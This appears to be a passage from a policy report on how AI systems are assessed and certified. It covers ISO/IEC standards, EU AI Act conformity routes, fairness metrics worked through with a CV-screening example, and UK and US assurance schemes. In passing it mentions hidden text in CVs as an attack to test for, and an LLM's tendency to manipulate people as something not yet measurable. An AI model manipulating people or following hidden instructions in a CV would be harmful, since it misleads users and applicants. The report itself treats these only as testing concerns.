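The people who wanted to certify the system alone have the better argument when a buyer is comparing two tools, because a finding about management can't show which tool selects better. But a certificate for an LLM-based tool can go out of date within weeks. If a laboratory tested release 4.2 and the vendor has since shipped 4.3, the buyer needs to know whether anyone tested 4.3, and whether anyone did depends on the vendor's management. The working draft did not settle whether a certificate should stay valid indefinitely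 unless the system's properties got worse, which nobody would know without retesting.

A joint scheme would therefore be useful, as long as its certificate listed the two findings separately. With a single mark, a buyer could not tell an excellent tool from a mediocre one whose vendor keeps good records.

ISO/IEC (2025) opened a ballot on a committee draft from the project on 20 November 2025, with the same stated scope as in 2024. The August 2026 text, a 24-page document sold by DIN, is a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The German accreditation body DAkkS, where project manager Susanne Kuch works, expects publication in late 2027. The standard will guide the owners of assessment schemes, but each owner will still decide what to certify.

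Scheme owners will also need a common way to describe the systems they certify, which 42007 does not provide. ISO/IEC have proposed a separate standard, 26741, for this. According to the proposal, descriptions of AI systems now vary in structure, terminology and detail, which makes it harder to compare results between assessment bodies, schemes and jurisdictions. For example, one body might describe the CV tool as an LLM with a set of instructions, while another might include the recruiter who reads the rejected CVs. The standard would set the minimum contents of a description, including the system's boundaries, purpose and operating context.

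### Standards for measuring and testing

ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022) specifies how to measure the performance of classifiers, which put each case into a category such as "shortlist" or "reject". It defines accuracy, precision, recall and many other measures, and covers the conditions for a fair test, such as representative data and safeguards against test information leaking into training. It also warns against relying on accuracy alone. For example, if 95 of 100 applicants are unsuitable, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate but misses all five suitable applicants.

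The specification includes tests of whether a difference between two systems is statistically significant. Its introduction gives the example of a new model with 97.8% accuracy on a dataset where the previous best model reached 96.2%. If the dataset has 500 cases, the new model makes 11 errors and the old one 19. McNemar's test, which the specification includes, uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models share no errors, there are 30 such cases, split 19 to 11 in favour of the new model. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. But if the old model also makes all 11 of the new model's errors, there are only eight such cases, all in the new model's favour, and chance would produce so uneven a split less than one time in a hundred. The same two accuracy figures can therefore be weak or strong evidence that the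 new model is better, so a laboratory should publish each model's result on every case.

ISO/IEC leave the choice of measure open because they consider that it depends on the use and the field. A draft replacement from ISO/IEC (2026) extends the methods to regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation. The draft would suit the CV tool better because the tool gives applicants scores.

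The 42119 series covers testing as a whole. Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2025), applies the existing software-testing standards to AI and adds two stages that ordinary software doesn't need, data quality testing and model testing. A team chooses its tests by listing what could go wrong and estimating how likely and how serious each problem would be. A team worried about bias against older applicants and a team worried about hidden text in CVs can therefore both follow the standard without running any of the same tests.

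Much of the series is still in preparation. Part 3, on verification and validation, is a final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026), and ISO/IEC (2025) registered Part 7, on red teaming, as a new project in April 2025. Part 8 matters most for the CV tool because it covers generative AI systems that turn text prompts into text. The ISO/IEC proposal describes current methods as fragmented, "with little consistency in how to conduct them", and aims to make results reproducible and comparable. Yet it excludes specific quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. Unless another document sets a minimum, a laboratory that sends 50 prompts and one that sends 5,000 could both conform.

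### One tool, five fairness verdicts

People could agree on all the data and arithmetic and still disagree about whether the CV tool is fair. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants. In group A, 50 are qualified, and the tool selects 45 people, 40 of them qualified. In group B, 20 are qualified, and the tool selects 18 people, 16 of them qualified.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) lists the first four tests in this table side by side. The fifth, equal precision, is also common.

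| Fairness test | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 45% | 18% | Fails, with a ratio of 0.40 |
| Equality of opportunity | True-positive rate: share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Predictive equality | False-positive rate: share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 2.5% | Fails |
| Equalised odds | True-positive and false-positive rates | 80% and 10% | 80% and 2.5% | Fails |
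| Equal precision | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 88.9% | 88.9% | Passes |

The selection-rate ratio is the impact ratio from New York's rule. An authority that required a ratio of at least 0.8 would reject this tool, while one that required equal true-positive rates would approve it, even if both assessed it correctly.

The disagreement follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, then

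selection rate = *p* × true-positive rate ÷ precision

When the true-positive rate and precision are the same for both groups, they cancel out of the ratio, which leaves 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40. In this case, the impact ratio only measures the difference in qualifications between the two pools. The false-positive rate also depends on *p*:

false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true-positive rate

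If the tool finds some qualified applicants but also selects some unqualified ones, it can't have the same true-positive rate, precision and false-positive rate for both groups unless the groups have the same share of qualified applicants. Better engineering can shrink the gap between groups by reducing errors, but can't close it while the tool still selects unqualified applicants.

The vendor could still raise the impact ratio to 0.8 by selecting more people from group B or fewer from group A. If it kept selecting 45 people from group A, it would need to select 36 from group B. Only 20 people in group B are qualified, so at least 16 of those selected would be unqualified. If it kept selecting 18 people from group B, it could select at most 22 from group A and would have to pass over at least 28 qualified people.

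The measures that take qualifications into account depend on somebody having labelled each applicant correctly. Testers call these labels "ground truth", but ISO/IEC note that the term does not imply that the labels always match reality. If past recruiters underrated group B, perhaps 35 of its members could in fact do the job. The tool selected only 18 people from that group, so it would have found at most 51% of those who were qualified, and the 80% figure would be a result of the recruiters' prejudice. The impact ratio doesn't require such labels, which makes it easier to check and harder to distort, but testers can't use it to distinguish a biased tool from an unequal pool of applicants.

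An assessor can avoid some of this trouble by publishing the counts behind the verdict: how many people in each group applied, were qualified, were selected by the tool, and were both qualified and selected. Another authority could then calculate its preferred measure without a new test, provided it accepted the labels and used the same groups.

### Thresholds by sector

Someone still has to choose what to measure and what minimum to require. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* argues that a general AI standard can't sensibly set either, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. It proposes that general standards specify the families of tests, the process obligations and the form of the evidence. Sector profiles, which are shorter documents for particular uses, would add the measures, operating conditions and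 thresholds.

In the paper's main example, a general standard describes how to test whether an AI system is robust and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A profile for hospital triage then sets the minimum share of positive cases (sensitivity) and negative cases (specificity) that the system must classify correctly, over stated ranges of how common the condition is (prevalence). A profile for rail transport uses the same tests with different thresholds and conditions.

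A tool's precision depends on prevalence, which here is the share of applicants who are qualified. With a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the CV tool's precision was 88.9% in a group where half the applicants were qualified. If only one applicant in ten were qualified, the same rates would give a precision of 47%, and just over half of the shortlist would be unqualified. A recruitment profile would therefore have to state what sort of applicant pool its threshold assumes.

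This approach is attractive for cross-border use because a laboratory could run one test and two authorities could judge the result against different thresholds. The general standard would also have to set how much variation between runs is acceptable. The paper proposes that laboratories first measure a system with fixed software versions and random seeds (the numbers that start a random process), then vary the conditions, as happens in real use, and report how much the results change. Two laboratories would agree if the measured property stayed within limits, even if the LLM worded its answers differently each time.

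The proposal also creates a new risk that a labour authority and the AI regulator will each assume the other has checked the tool's fairness. The paper acknowledges this risk and recommends cooperation and cross-training, which seem necessary but would not by themselves settle who is responsible.

A more basic objection is that fixed thresholds would lock in immature science. The same paper concedes that benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance, and that single scores for generative systems are fragile. Once a threshold exists, vendors will aim for it, even if the underlying test turns out to be poor. Standards also change slowly. ISO/IEC 42007 will have taken more than three years from proposal to publication if it appears in late 2027. The racial gap that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* measured in OpenAI's models reversed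 and then disappeared in less time than that.

That is a good reason not to fix a pass mark for, say, an LLM's tendency to manipulate people, which nobody can yet measure reliably. It is a weaker reason for selection rates, which are simple to calculate. The argument there is mostly about how much inequality to tolerate, and better science won't settle it. When a standard leaves out thresholds, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, each vendor sets its own, often where applicants can't see it. Critics can at least challenge a threshold that is published.

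Separating the layers would reduce the damage from a badly chosen threshold, because a committee could revise a profile without changing the test methods. Laboratories could also always report the measured value and its uncertainty along with the pass or fail, so that people could compare an old result with a new threshold. Where nobody knows the right threshold, the paper suggests releasing a system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of harm. For example, one hospital might first use the CV tool for one job, with a recruiter reading every rejected application.

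## How does conformity assessment work under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act gives some standards a legal effect that ISO/IEC standards don't have on their own. The Act treats AI systems much as older EU laws treat toys or medical devices. A provider (the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements and mark it with the letters CE before selling it. The provider can then sell the system in all 27 member states without a second assessment.

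The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed parts of the assessment procedure.

### The route of a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party assessment under that law. AI software in some medical devices is an example. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, names CV-sorting software as one such use.

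Some systems in these eight areas are exempt from the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk. A program that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. Its provider must document why the program is exempt and register it in an EU database, although the 2026 amendment reduced the information required. The CV-scoring tool can't use this exemption because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that does so is always high-risk under the Act.

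The vendor of the CV tool therefore has to take these steps:

1. It builds the tool to meet the requirements. It must manage risks, check its data for bias, make the tool keep logs, write instructions for employers and let a recruiter oversee the tool and overrule it. The tool also needs an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the vendor needs a quality management system.
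2. It writes technical documentation that explains how the tool works, how the vendor tested it and how it meets each requirement.
3. It carries out the conformity assessment, or has a notified body do so where the Act requires one.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
5. It adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software.
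6. It registers itself and the tool in the EU database.
7. It monitors the tool after sale and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for hiring tools and no maximum gap between groups of applicants. Two vendors could complete all seven steps and still disagree about what makes a tool "appropriate".

Checking for bias also requires data that vendors often lack. To compare selection rates by ethnicity, the vendor must know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as special category data and normally forbids companies to process. The Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendment extended this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, so an employer could use its own applicants' ethnicity data to check for bias where strictly necessary.

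A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects the system's compliance and the vendor didn't plan for it in the first assessment. Replacing the LLM inside the CV tool could easily count. But vendors can describe some future changes in the first assessment, so the same update may require a new assessment for one vendor and not for another.

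### Who carries out the assessment

| Route | Systems | Assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control | Most uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | The provider's own declaration |
| Notified body under the AI Act | Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, unless the provider applies harmonised standards in full and chooses internal control | A notified body | A certificate, followed by the provider's declaration |
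| Product safety | AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | One declaration that covers both laws |

Under internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the technical documentation shows a compliant system, and that it designed and monitors the system as documented. This is a first-party assessment that ends in a declaration, and nobody outside the company has to see any of it before the sale. An employer in Singapore who sees the CE marking on a CV-screening tool therefore knows that the vendor has made a legally binding declaration that the tool complies with the Act, but not that a third party has certified it.

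A notified body examines the management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more tests or run its own, and it can use the training and test data. It can also demand access to the trained model if other means of checking have failed. Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years and can be renewed after reassessment. The body's identification number appears next to the CE marking, so buyers can tell whether a third party was involved.

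Under Article 43 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), the provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. If the standards don't exist, or the provider hasn't applied them in full, it must use a notified body. As of late 2026, no harmonised standard covers the Act's requirements for the system itself, so a company selling emotion-recognition software like that in the RIOT installation would need a notified body. For systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*.

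For every other use in Annex III, internal control is the only route, as Compliance Kit's guide for companies, *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, also explains. According to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers' experience is in product safety, and the risks of hiring or credit software differ in kind. Lawmakers therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", and the Commission can extend it to other Annex III uses later.

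The first reason is fairly convincing. Kuch and Kirmes found that assessors have no standard measure of bias in a dataset, so a notified body would have had little to check the CV tool against. But the vendor lacks such a measure too, and it has a financial interest in the result. Internal control relies on market surveillance authorities to catch false declarations afterwards. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A rejected applicant is unlikely to notice a bias that appears only across thousands of applications, so the authorities will have to look for such cases themselves.

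The product-safety route adds the AI requirements to an assessment that the manufacturer already needs. The 2026 amendment clarifies that a product with high-risk AI doesn't automatically need a notified body. If the product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, that option remains, provided the standards also cover the AI requirements. The amendment also clarifies that if a system comes under both Annex III and a product law in Section A, the provider follows the product procedure.

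The amendment also allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for products where product-specific law already gives equal protection. This would spare manufacturers some duplicate work, but an outsider comparing two CE-marked systems would have to check which law each requirement came from.

### Are there enough notified bodies?

Each member state has an authority that examines organisations applying to become notified bodies and designates those that are competent and independent. These rules have applied since August 2025. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it reported delays in designating both the national authorities and the assessment bodies. The final regulation cites the delay in setting up these national arrangements as one reason the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

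The amendment is meant to make assessment bodies available sooner in two ways. First, where a product law has its own designation procedure, a body can submit a single application and undergo one joint examination for both that law and the AI Act. Second, bodies already notified under the product laws may, under certain conditions, assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for such products apply, so it will help manufacturers who start early. Bodies that want to continue these assessments after that will need a designation under the AI Act.

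A provider can choose any notified body in the EU that is designated for its type of system, which makes differences between countries less important. A Maltese maker of facial-recognition software could go to a German body if Malta had none. The Act also allows for bodies outside the EU if their country has an agreement with the EU. The Commission's public NANDO database lists the designated bodies and their tasks. If only a few countries designate bodies, the bodies in those countries will get most of the applications, and providers may have to wait.

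Before the Commission extends third-party assessment to uses such as hiring, it must consider how well self-assessment ("internal control") works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. If they lack capacity, CV-screening tools could remain under self-assessment even if it works badly.

### How a citation creates the presumption

For the AI Act, the Commission requests harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the legal presumption of conformity.

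According to the European Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then disprove conformity. If the Official Journal cites a standard on logging and the CV tool's vendor follows it, an authority that finds the logs inadequate would have to show that they break the law. Without a cited standard, the vendor must describe its own solution in the technical documentation and be ready to persuade the authority that it satisfies the Act.

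Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the vendor can always show in another way that it complies with the Act. For example, it can use an ISO/IEC standard as supporting evidence, but the authority doesn't have to accept that evidence.

The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Each cited standard therefore has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. A vendor that follows only the logging standard is not presumed to meet the requirements on bias. If a standard contained a poor test of bias, vendors with unfair tools could pass it and still be presumed to conform until an authority showed otherwise or the Commission withdrew its citation of the standard.

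The European Commission's review is meant to prevent this. In its 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission describes the checklist it uses. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

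If the standards fail, the Commission can write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity. In its reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do so and preferred to consider guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. With guidance, the vendor would know how the Commission interprets the law but would still bear the burden of proof.

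### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. After the standards committee missed that deadline, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of August 2025, which the committee also missed.

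The standards were difficult to draft from the start because the request covered ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, and JTC 21 had to write much of the material from scratch. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts from 35 countries over working methods and participation rules, and attributes them to a tension between finishing on time and reaching a broad consensus on sound technical rules.

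In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the plan. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments before the public enquiry, when national members vote and outsiders can comment. If the enquiry went well, the committee would skip the usual formal vote and publish the standards.

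Under this procedure, comments made during a successful enquiry go into the next version of the standard. If a trade union pointed out that a bias test missed older applicants, the first version could be published with the fault still in it. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but that would cause another delay. CEN and CENELEC call the procedure exceptional and temporary.

The EU then postponed its deadlines. The rules for Annex III systems, including the CV tool, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. The delay gave Annex III vendors that had waited another 16 months to prepare, after others had already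 spent money preparing without knowing which standards would count.

### The first harmonised standard and the missing ones

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, it applies as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It is the first standard to create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Providers who follow it are presumed to meet the Act's duty to have a quality management system.

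CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) outlines the October 2025 draft of the standard. The provider identifies the legal requirements that apply to it, writes a strategy for complying with them and assigns responsibilities. It then needs procedures for the system's whole life. These cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as design, verification and validation, data management, changes, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and faults. A clause on the supply chain is especially relevant to the CV tool if its LLM comes from another company.

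The European draft standard resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in form, and one of its annexes shows how the two correspond, but they differ in purpose. Under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation sets its own objectives, whereas in the European draft quality means compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act but rejected it because its overall objective and concept of risk were fundamentally different. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its procedures, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

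Under EN 18286, the vendor must consider fundamental rights, which makes the standard more useful to job applicants than a management system built around the vendor's own goals. But the draft's advice on consulting affected people, such as applicants, is in an informative annex, so it isn't binding. The standard also doesn't fit neatly with the Commission's checklist, because it has clauses on the provider's competence and resources. Such clauses are hard to avoid when the Act itself regulates how the provider runs its business, but they mean that the first available presumption of conformity provides little information about any particular AI system.

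The other main standards were still drafts in October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists them by title ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

| Subject | Document | What the CV tool's vendor must settle itself until a standard is cited |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286, cited | Nothing, if it follows the standard |
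| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Which remaining risks are acceptable |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Whether its CVs represent the applicants |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Which fairness measure to use, and how large a gap to allow |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | What to record, what to tell employers and how a recruiter can step in |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Which attacks to test, such as hidden text in a CV |
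| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | How to organise and record its own assessment |

On accuracy, the European list includes a draft standard for computer vision, prEN 18281, which does not help in assessing a system that reads CVs. ISO and IEC are developing a standard for evaluating language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, which would be closer to what the vendor needs.

The bias draft will probably matter most for comparing hiring tools. Its full title refers to "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias", but doesn't make clear whether the standard will prescribe a fairness measure or let the provider choose. The Act requires the provider to look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps against them, but it names no metric. At present, one provider could report equal true-positive rates and another an impact ratio, and both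 could argue that they had complied.

If the Commission applied its checklist strictly, it would find it hard to accept a standard that lets providers choose their own metric, because assessments using different metrics are hard to compare. Yet a single compulsory metric would suit few of the uses in Annex III. For example, a lender later learns which of the borrowers it accepted repaid, while an employer rarely finds out how good the rejected applicants were. As a sensible compromise, the standard could require providers to publish several measures, with the counts behind them, and leave the pass mark to sector profiles.

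### Who decides what is fair?

Choosing a bias metric is partly a political decision, and JTC 21 is a committee of private organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, called it "deeply problematic" to delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body, because standards were being used for the first time to put fundamental rights and fairness requirements into practice (Euronews, 2025). By its count, civil society made up only 9% of the committee's members.

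In questions printed in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory also complained that JTC 21 published no minutes or list of participants and bound its members to confidentiality. In July 2025 it took the matter to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the committee to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and wanted consultants to name their clients.

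The Commission answered that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus, and that it can't dictate the technical content. But it can monitor the work, and seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. It reviews each standard before citation, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. It also argued that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

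The Commission cited a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. The 9% figure is consistent with this because it covers civil society alone. Neither figure is enough to determine how much influence companies have, because outsiders can't see whom the experts work for. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

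The Commission had better evidence on particular roles. An association of small businesses leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. CEN and CENELEC similarly defend their process by describing JTC 21 as having the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation and stressing that the public enquiry remains open under the accelerated procedure. But a small association may struggle to keep an expert in meetings for years, and the Commission acknowledged that cost and the length of the process still hold such groups back.

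The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration. It says the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, its review of finished standards was meaningful, and it was working to involve civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

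This decision clears the Commission's conduct but doesn't establish that the committee's work is open enough. The legal argument over minutes is also unsettled. The Commission relied on a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. It concluded from that ruling that there could be no such interest in the supporting documents. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

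The objection is stronger for some standards than for others. The format of a log is mostly a technical matter, and engineers may well be the right people to settle it. But job applicants have as much right as vendors to an opinion on how many qualified applicants a tool may wrongly reject, and from which groups. If the standard left that question out, each vendor would decide it alone, which would be no more democratic.

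The committee could answer much of the complaint, and still rely on its experts, by publishing its reasons for choosing a metric and the affiliations of the experts who took part. The Commission's standardisation request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve small businesses and social groups. The Commission could ask for published minutes in its next request, although the standards bodies could decline that request.

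## How do other jurisdictions assess AI systems?

Outside the EU, the vendor of the CV-screening tool would face fewer compulsory assessments and more optional ones. The United Kingdom is trying to improve the quality of AI assessors, the United States offers companies a framework for managing risk, and Singapore gives them testing software. China sets numerical pass marks, but for services that generate content for the public. South Korea encourages certification without requiring it. None of the five national governments requires the vendor to get third-party certification before selling the tool.

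### United Kingdom: better assessors first

The UK has no general AI law. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), treats assurance largely as an industry that Britain could lead. DSIT counted 524 companies in this market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It expects that figure to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down. This eighteenfold increase in eleven years is an optimistic forecast from a department that wants the industry to grow.

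The first of four problems DSIT identified is that buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, had not accredited any existing AI assurance certifications, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (Whittaker, in *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*). The second is that firms struggle to find staff who understand machine learning as well as law, ethics and standards. Firms have to train auditors themselves because practical courses are scarce and expensive, according to a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association (*Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap*, 2025).

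The third problem is access to information. A vendor may refuse to show an auditor how its CV tool works because it wants to protect its trade secrets or doesn't know what the auditor needs. Finally, assurance firms have little incentive to invest in new test methods, and they know less about the newest models than the developers do.

For the quality problem, DSIT considered three remedies, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute, compares:

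- Certify or register individual professionals, such as AI auditors.
- Certify particular processes, such as a firm's method of performance testing.
- Have UKAS accredit whole firms.

DSIT chose to start with individuals rather than processes or firms. Certifying processes would quickly have made methods more consistent, but a similar scheme in cyber security had put many firms off because it was slow and expensive. A certified method might also be out of date within a year or two. There were too few standards to accredit firms against, and Wiggin (2025), another law firm, quotes DSIT's view that the market was too young for general requirements that would suit every assurance firm. DSIT even thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body.

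Certifying individuals is probably the least useful of the three for comparing AI systems. A professional certificate shows that an auditor understands fairness measures, but two certified auditors could still choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions about the CV tool. A certified process would at least specify the method. DSIT's objection is reasonable, since nobody can certify a bias test before people agree on one. But whoever writes the auditors' exam will face the same problem, because they will have to decide what a competent bias audit looks like.

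Progress since then has been slow. The consortium meant to build the profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body that leads it, lists UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the members in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The consortium has an initial term of one year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information auditors need from developers.

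By September 2026 all three tasks were under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), but the industry still had no agreed list of skills and no professional body to uphold standards. DSIT had planned to take the first applications to its £11 million innovation fund in spring 2026, but techUK still described it as about to open. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) says the money is for pilots, prototypes and new methods in eight industrial sectors, with a focus on highly capable AI.

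Two other projects may do more to make assessments comparable. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, has opened a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common benchmarks and metrics. UKAS is developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, which should make the certificates more trustworthy evidence of how companies manage AI.

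The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026. Its successor has kept Kanishka Narayan as AI minister and given him a seat at the cabinet table. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised details "in the coming months" of support for AI verification (checking claims about how developers built and tested their systems). In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, a significant role in shaping technical standards. A compulsory assessment still looks distant. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces an AI law, and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get one.

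*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes introducing accreditation earlier for part of the market. The AI Security Institute would help write requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS would approve the firms that meet them. (The paper calls this certification, but it is accreditation.) The government could then buy from a list of approved firms. The institute is a security research body, so ministers would first have to widen its remit. Starting with one demanding customer seems more practical than looking for requirements that suit all 524 companies.

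For now, the CV tool's vendor can hire any British assurance firm, agree with it on what to examine and keep the report private. Data protection law would probably require an employer to complete a data protection impact assessment before using the tool, but this is a first-party document that the employer does not have to publish.

### United States: a framework with no pass mark

The main national reference in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which NIST published in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST divides the work into four functions, which the CV tool's vendor might carry out like this:

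1. Govern: the vendor decides who is responsible for the tool's risks, writes policies and settles how much risk it will tolerate. This function supports the other three and continues throughout the tool's life.
2. Map: the vendor describes what the tool is for, who will use it and whom it affects. It also lists what could go wrong.
3. Measure: the vendor chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, tests the tool and records the results. It also records the risks that it can't measure. People who didn't build the tool should take part in regular assessments.
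4. Manage: the vendor decides whether to release the tool, deals with the most serious risks first and plans how to respond to failures, including how to switch the tool off.

The functions contain 72 outcomes. For one of them, the organisation has to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A vendor that measured and documented an impact ratio of 0.67 would achieve this outcome, as would one that documented 0.92. NIST states that the framework doesn't prescribe risk tolerance, so the organisation, its customers or its regulators have to decide which ratio is acceptable.

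NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no thresholds and no minimum set of tests, so it yields no pass or fail. An organisation can use as much of it as it likes, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. With ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, an outside auditor checks a company against the requirements before it gets a certificate. A vendor that advertises that it "aligns with NIST" is making a first-party claim that could refer to all 72 of the framework's outcomes or to a handful.

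Like ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework has to suit very different organisations, so NIST had good reason to leave out a pass mark. Buyers can still use it as a common list of questions. If two vendors of CV-screening tools both describe how they measured bias, whom they consulted and which risks they couldn't measure, an employer can see which vendor was more thorough, though not necessarily which tool is fairer.

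NIST has added detail to its framework since 2023. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists twelve risks, including false statements and harmful bias, and suggests more than 200 actions. Its 2026 work on automated benchmarks and on tests tailored to an organisation's goals covers measurement methods, which the framework mostly does not specify.

The framework's content has also become political. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028. How a revision treats bias matters a lot for hiring tools, because fairness is one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the 2023 text.

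A voluntary framework can gain legal effect when a legislature refers to it. A 2025 Texas AI law gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. The NIST profile has no pass mark, so a court would have to decide what "substantially complies" means.

Under the framework alone, the CV tool's vendor would do its own assessment and produce an internal risk file. New York City separately requires a bias audit, but this requirement is local.

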